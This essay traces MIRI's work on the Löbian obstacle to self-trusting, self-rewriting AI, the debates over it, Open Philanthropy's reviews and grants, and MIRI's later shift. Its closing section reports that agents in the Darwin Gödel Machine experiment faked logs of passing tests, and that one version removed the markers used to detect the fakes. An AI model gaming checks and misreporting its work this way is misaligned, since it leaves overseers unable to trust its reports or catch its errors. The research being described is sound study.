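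Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. They argued that a system with such a brittle design would break down long before it became powerful, because the world changes all the time. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing beliefs from goals. If an AI believes that objects fall upwards, it will make bad predictions, and the parts of the system that still work can notice the error. If a rewrite corrupts a tenth of the AI's goal, the rest of the system can't detect the error from any observation. This is his best reason for treating rewrites that affect goals differently from ordinary learning.

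Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky, argued that a very long series of rewrites needs formal proof because the risk from each rewrite accumulates. The only way she knew to become confident enough about each rewrite was a proof checked by computer. Steinhardt suggested martingales instead, which are random processes whose average next value equals their present value. Related processes, whose values do not rise on average, can be used to bound accumulated risk. For example, if a measure of danger is never negative and no rewrite raises it on average, the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 per cent, however many rewrites there are.

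Fallenstein accepted that this allowed somewhat larger risks on some steps. But someone still has to show that a rewrite does not raise the danger on average, which requires abstract reasoning because nobody can run an experiment to see how today's rewrite will behave once the AI is vastly more powerful.

The two continued the argument in late 2013 in the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. Fallenstein asked him to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain making billions of changes to itself. She expected it either to end up with different values or to stop early because it could not be confident enough to go on. Steinhardt agreed that they mainly disagreed about whether some more human-like form of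 reasoning could avoid Löb's theorem and still be reliable enough, but neither had an example that settled it. Paul Christiano, who joined the discussion, thought the human case missed the point because, although people may well reason that "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality", nobody yet had a formal framework that captured such reasoning.

Yudkowsky's point about changed conditions is a good objection to relying on tests alone, but it doesn't show that proof would do better. A proof based on a description of the oscillator that left out radio signals would have missed the same failure. MIRI's researchers partly allowed for this. Yudkowsky wanted theorems about the AI's reasoning rather than the outside world, and Fallenstein expected an AI to prove how its code behaves on ideal hardware and to use probability for everything else. Used this way, proof protects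 against mistakes in rewriting the code but not against a badly chosen goal.

### Problems that unlimited computing power would not solve

Soares's second premise is that we do not yet understand a task if we could not do it even with unlimited computing power. MIRI calls studying a problem under that assumption of unlimited computing power "unbounded analysis". Soares asks the reader to imagine a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories. Nobody knows how to write a program that would make it produce as much diamond as possible.

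Some other tasks look just as hard but are solvable in this sense. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program with unlimited computing power could try every possible explanation of the box up to some size, keep those that fit what it had seen, and choose the answers with the highest predicted scores. It needs only those scores, so it never has to look inside an explanation. The diamond program, by contrast, has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count the bonds between them. It must also keep the same goal when it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares wrote that most AI research deals with problems that people can already solve in principle, while MIRI works on problems that they can't yet solve even in principle.

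Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the post, replied that unlimited computing power could make the right method harder to find. He argued that a program that can calculate everything will model the far future in such detail that defining a goal over it becomes almost impossible, whereas children start with small models of the world and extend their values as the models grow. Soares answered that a program can always leave computing power unused. Another commenter thought that assuming unlimited computing power might still direct researchers' attention to the wrong questions, because a limited system has no single complete model of the world. It switches between rough and detailed models as needed, so the problem of keeping a goal fixed takes a different form.

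The Löbian obstacle gives this objection some support. The simplification removed the limit on computing power that makes trust necessary. With unlimited computing power, a parent AI could simulate its successor, so MIRI had to rule this out separately with the Vingean principle.

Cannell also argued that in fields such as computer graphics, the best systems combine many special-purpose approximations, which people test by experiment because they are too complicated to analyse. Soares replied that designers of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, could have said the same. Judea Pearl and others later developed probabilistic graphical models, which replaced a whole class of improvised methods with one theory. Cannell answered that those models had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were replacing them almost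 everywhere else. Pearl's work shows that a missing concept can matter a great deal, but Cannell's reply is a reason to doubt that practical progress always depends on finding one.

### From a solution in principle to a real design

The third premise is that solving a problem in principle produces ideas that carry over to any design. Soares's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with enough power could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. By Soares's count, Deep Blue came 46 years after Shannon's paper. No practical program searches every continuation, but programmers needed the idea of a full search before they could approximate it.

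Yudkowsky had used the same example in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, but he cautioned that nobody could be certain the problems in the tiling paper had the same relation to realistic self-modifying AI.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2018 in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world where people want to send a rocket to the Moon but have not discovered Newton's mechanics. A researcher studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. A sceptic asks what this has to do with real rockets. The researcher answers that she doesn't expect anyone to reach the Moon by cannon, but that people who cannot explain the cannonball's path do not understand the forces that will act on the rocket. The cannonball, which keeps coming back to where it started, stands for the tiling agent.

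The dialogue explains clearly how MIRI could value the obstacle without predicting that real systems would run into it. It is weaker as an argument, because the reader already knows that the same laws govern cannonballs and rockets, whereas MIRI's critics disputed whether a single theory covers both proof-based agents and real AI systems.

Jonah Sinick made this objection in the discussion of the tiling paper. He thought there might be ten billion equally likely models of a future AI, so work on any one of them had almost no chance of being relevant. He wrote that one could as well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky said he would welcome a paper showing how one economy could build another while keeping the same basic prices. He wanted people to have some exact model so that they could say what it failed to do. For example, once the tiling paper had separated the part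 of an agent that suggests actions from the part that checks them, he could explain why this separation fails for agents that reason with probabilities.

Karnofsky accepted that the philosophical problems needed solving but thought that people should wait for better tools. In his words, "the correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". Without such tools, he put the chance of success at close to zero. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast to leave time for the work, and that it was not clear that anyone could build an AI that was both very helpful with these problems and safe. Soares added that it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to design a reliable one.

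This dispute depends partly on forecasts of how long AI systems will be capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. If that period is long, Karnofsky's plan is better, because experiments can show which theoretical questions matter. If it is short, early theory is worth more, but only if it turns out to apply to the systems that people build.

### What past successes can show

Soares's last premise is that the approach has worked before. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before electronic computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a firm foundation after centuries in which mathematicians' reasoning about it had led to paradoxes. Shannon laid the theoretical foundation for computer chess. Soares concluded that people are poor at predicting technology but, with enough effort, fairly good at laying its theoretical foundations decades ahead.

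All of these examples are successes. Soares does not say how many theories built for a future technology were never used, so the examples don't show how often the approach works. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules were complete before Shannon began.

MIRI's own staff had raised similar doubts in 2013. In the interview with Fallenstein, Muehlhauser mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve despite decades of effort, and he noted that the problem of keeping goals stable through self-modification was less well defined than famous mathematical conjectures. Fallenstein called MIRI's approach unusual and risky. She said that someone who wanted to avoid dead ends would choose a topic with a smaller gap between present knowledge and the goal. She still preferred to start immediately, because she feared there would be too little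 time left if they waited until people understood how advanced AI would work.

MIRI's filters could also let through a problem that mathematicians can work on today only because it leaves out what makes the real problem hard. Fallenstein defended the approach by saying that scientists often begin with a small part of a problem they cannot attack directly, as when psychologists who wanted to understand the mind started by training rats to press levers. Yudkowsky pointed to the later chapters of the tiling paper, which describe harder problems about agents that use probabilities and agents with limited computing power. The paper does not solve either problem, but he thought neither would have made much sense to readers who had not first worked through the logical version.

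## The 2016 Open Philanthropy review and the objection from machine learning

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, had criticised MIRI in 2012, partly because so few experts endorsed it. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he explained why he had changed his mind about what the lack of endorsements meant. He used to assume that computer scientists had strong arguments against MIRI's concerns and weren't bothering to state them. After talking to people who worked on AI, he concluded that most of them had little interest in the question and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

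The foundation therefore designed its own review. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisers reading each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. At the end, staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

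### Findings and grant

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers thought a supervised student would produce considerably more.

The advisers generally did not believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from advanced AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, so programmers do not write out the rules. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. The advisers' doubt about this scenario is the review's most damaging finding, because ten years later the most capable AI systems are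 products of deep learning.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still made a grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, thought MIRI's research might improve, and valued MIRI's early description of the problem of giving AI the right goals.

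MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but thought the criticisms reasonable. It had warned beforehand that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, the reviews are weak evidence about progress, but Open Philanthropy saw no better way to assess it.

### The only paper on self-trust

Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. Only Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on the theorem prover HOL4 was about systems that reason about themselves. The 2013 tiling paper was too old to qualify, and Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff so it could judge what another new researcher might add. The review's published evidence on the Löbian obstacle therefore comes from three people's reviews of one paper.

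Those reviews appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewer was impressed and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on a self-updating program and apparently had not built a working proof checker inside the logic.

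Soares had given this paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, because he expected that most readers would not understand it. Its favourable review suggests that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the reviewers' low opinion of the other papers.

Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewer how novel and difficult the work was and what the paper added to the theory of reasoning. It asked only its own advisers whether the work would make AI safer. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than most safety research. The other thought it about as promising as the rest of the proposals they had seen. Both doubted that practical AI systems would run into the obstacle.

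### Do heuristics avoid the obstacle?

The less favourable adviser expected future agents to rely on heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) and to use logic only where it helped. The adviser thought that if people built agents that worked by proving theorems, it would probably happen much later, and that easier solutions, such as the finite tower of theories, would probably be available.

The other adviser thought that a system reasoning with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the same kinds of evidence that people use. The adviser also doubted that anyone would understand practical systems well enough to prove much about them, and expected developers to train them to reason well and find out by experiment how reliable they were.

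Soares replied that heuristics approximate something, and if what they approximate would not work, the heuristics probably won't work well either. He added that self-referential paradoxes also arise in systems that are not based on logic.

The procrastination paradox gives Soares's reply some support. A machine that follows the rule "leave the button to tomorrow's version, which is as good as I am" will never press the button, just like the agents that reason with proofs or probabilities. But a machine that also kept records would notice after a week that the button was still unpressed, and it could drop the rule. Its self-trust would rest on experience, and *Logical Induction* showed that a reasoner can learn to trust its later beliefs in roughly this way. Soares's reply therefore applies only to heuristics that imitate the kind of self-trust that fails, and he did not show that practical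 systems would need them.

The advisers' objection has a gap too. A heuristic reasoner can approve a successor without a proof, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle, but the reasoner's approval may be wrong. In the greenhouse, a parent might approve a successor after watching it choose the water valve a thousand times, without discovering that it opens the bleach valve and kills the plants whenever the water runs out.

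Soares conceded much of the objection, agreeing that people would most likely be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably not have similar trouble. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without understanding how it reasons. He was also more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first. The review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper could not settle either question.

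### Christiano's case for leaving the problem to AI

The more favourable adviser agreed with Paul Christiano's essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Christiano had worked on the obstacle and tended to be the most optimistic of the four advisers about MIRI's work.

1. Suppose that an agent, A, shares our values and estimates things as well as people do.
2. A is deciding whether to build another agent, B. The amount of good that B would do is one more thing to estimate.
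3. A's estimate is as good as a person's, so it will not predictably be too high or too low.
4. A therefore gives B's existence the right weight in its decision, without any special theory of self-trust.

Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such an AI. The argument assumes that the AI already shares our values, which is a large part of what safety researchers are trying to achieve. It also assumes that human-level judgement is good enough to assess a successor that may be much more capable than any human.

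Christiano also answered MIRI's argument that small risks accumulate over a very long series of rewrites. He thought that far fewer steps matter. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as productive, and by then its earlier design work is obsolete. With Yudkowsky's one-in-a-thousand risk per step, the goal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten rewrites. Developers could also save up small changes and install them together. Christiano estimated that this would slow progress by less than a quarter.

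This is a good answer to the part of MIRI's argument that depends on the number of rewrites, but it does not show that each large rewrite is safe. A 30 per cent improvement might carry far more than a one-in-a-thousand risk. Christiano thought the risk was low for other reasons. A dangerous error would have to subtly change the program's goal while leaving it working almost exactly as intended, and he thought most errors were not like that. Earlier versions could also monitor their successors.

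Christiano accepted that self-reference might be a useful test problem for theories of logical uncertainty, but he didn't think this was why MIRI studied it. Soares said in his 2016 comments that this was close to the main reason, because work on reflection was meant mainly to improve understanding of reasoners that cannot deduce everything that follows from what they know. If so, the two disagreed less about the obstacle than about how much the wider theory would help.

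### Dewey's estimate and the larger grant

In 2017 Dewey gave his own view of "highly reliable agent design", MIRI's name for its work on Vingean reflection, logical uncertainty, decision theory and related problems. The best case he could construct for it was that designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, that even small mistakes could be catastrophic, and that people may be unable to correct a very capable system afterwards. This argument did not depend on the Löbian obstacle or any other particular failure.

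Dewey estimated a 10 per cent chance that this research, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build safe AI. Ignoring competing approaches, he put the chance at about 20 per cent. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system, and he would have expected more AI researchers to support the work if it were very promising. He then halved the figure because he expected that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve would solve most of the problem. He still favoured funding the research at about its existing scale, since few others were likely to pay for it.

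Soares answered with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. The choice looked minor, but it still causes security flaws decades later. Soares thought most serious design flaws were less likely to end in catastrophe than in an AI that failed to work, or one whose developers saw that it had the wrong goals but couldn't correct them.

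Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was still less than the annual sum it had decided against in 2016. The main new evidence was a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

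Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it now had a firmer basis for thinking that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The new review praised a result about logical uncertainty. That praise supports work on the Löbian obstacle only to the extent that the obstacle helped lead MIRI to the result.

### MIRI changes course

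By then MIRI had started a second line of research. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described an attempt to find new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks through many small corrections. Researchers tested their ideas by writing software, and MIRI kept the technical details private. MIRI also continued its work on Agent Foundations.

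Soares said both programmes aimed at "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He counted MIRI's early statement of the Löbian obstacle among its contributions. He also reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem while working on something else, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". The update did not explain the solution, so outsiders could not assess it.

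According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI about $7.7 million in April 2020, its largest grant to that point. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the newer programme after making less progress than expected. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's judgement that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Work on agent foundations continued.

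By January 2024, MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, as its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI shifted its emphasis from technical research to policy and public advocacy. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, giving a personal opinion, still considered the Agent Foundations team a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

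MIRI changed course because it was pessimistic about how much time was left, which doesn't show that the obstacle was a poor choice of problem. But MIRI's attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent failed, and the leading AI companies kept using gradient descent. This counts against Soares's hope in 2016 that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first.

### Self-modification without proofs

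In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites itself without proving anything about the result. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which requires proofs. Zhang and colleagues considered those proofs impossible to obtain in practice and used tests instead.

The program starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it edit files and run commands. The agent proposes a change to its own software, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, from which the program picks versions to change further. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

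The Löbian obstacle did not arise in the experiment, as Open Philanthropy's advisers would have expected. But the experiment avoided much of what worried MIRI, because the language model itself stayed fixed, the researchers chose the tests, and no version had to judge whether a more capable successor would keep the same goals.

The experiment also showed how tests can mislead. Some agents faked logs that made it look as if they had run tests on their code and passed. When Zhang and colleagues asked the program to fix this problem, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the fakes. This supports MIRI's distrust of testing, but requiring a proof that the new version would score higher on the same measure would have allowed the same change, because the measure itself was faulty.
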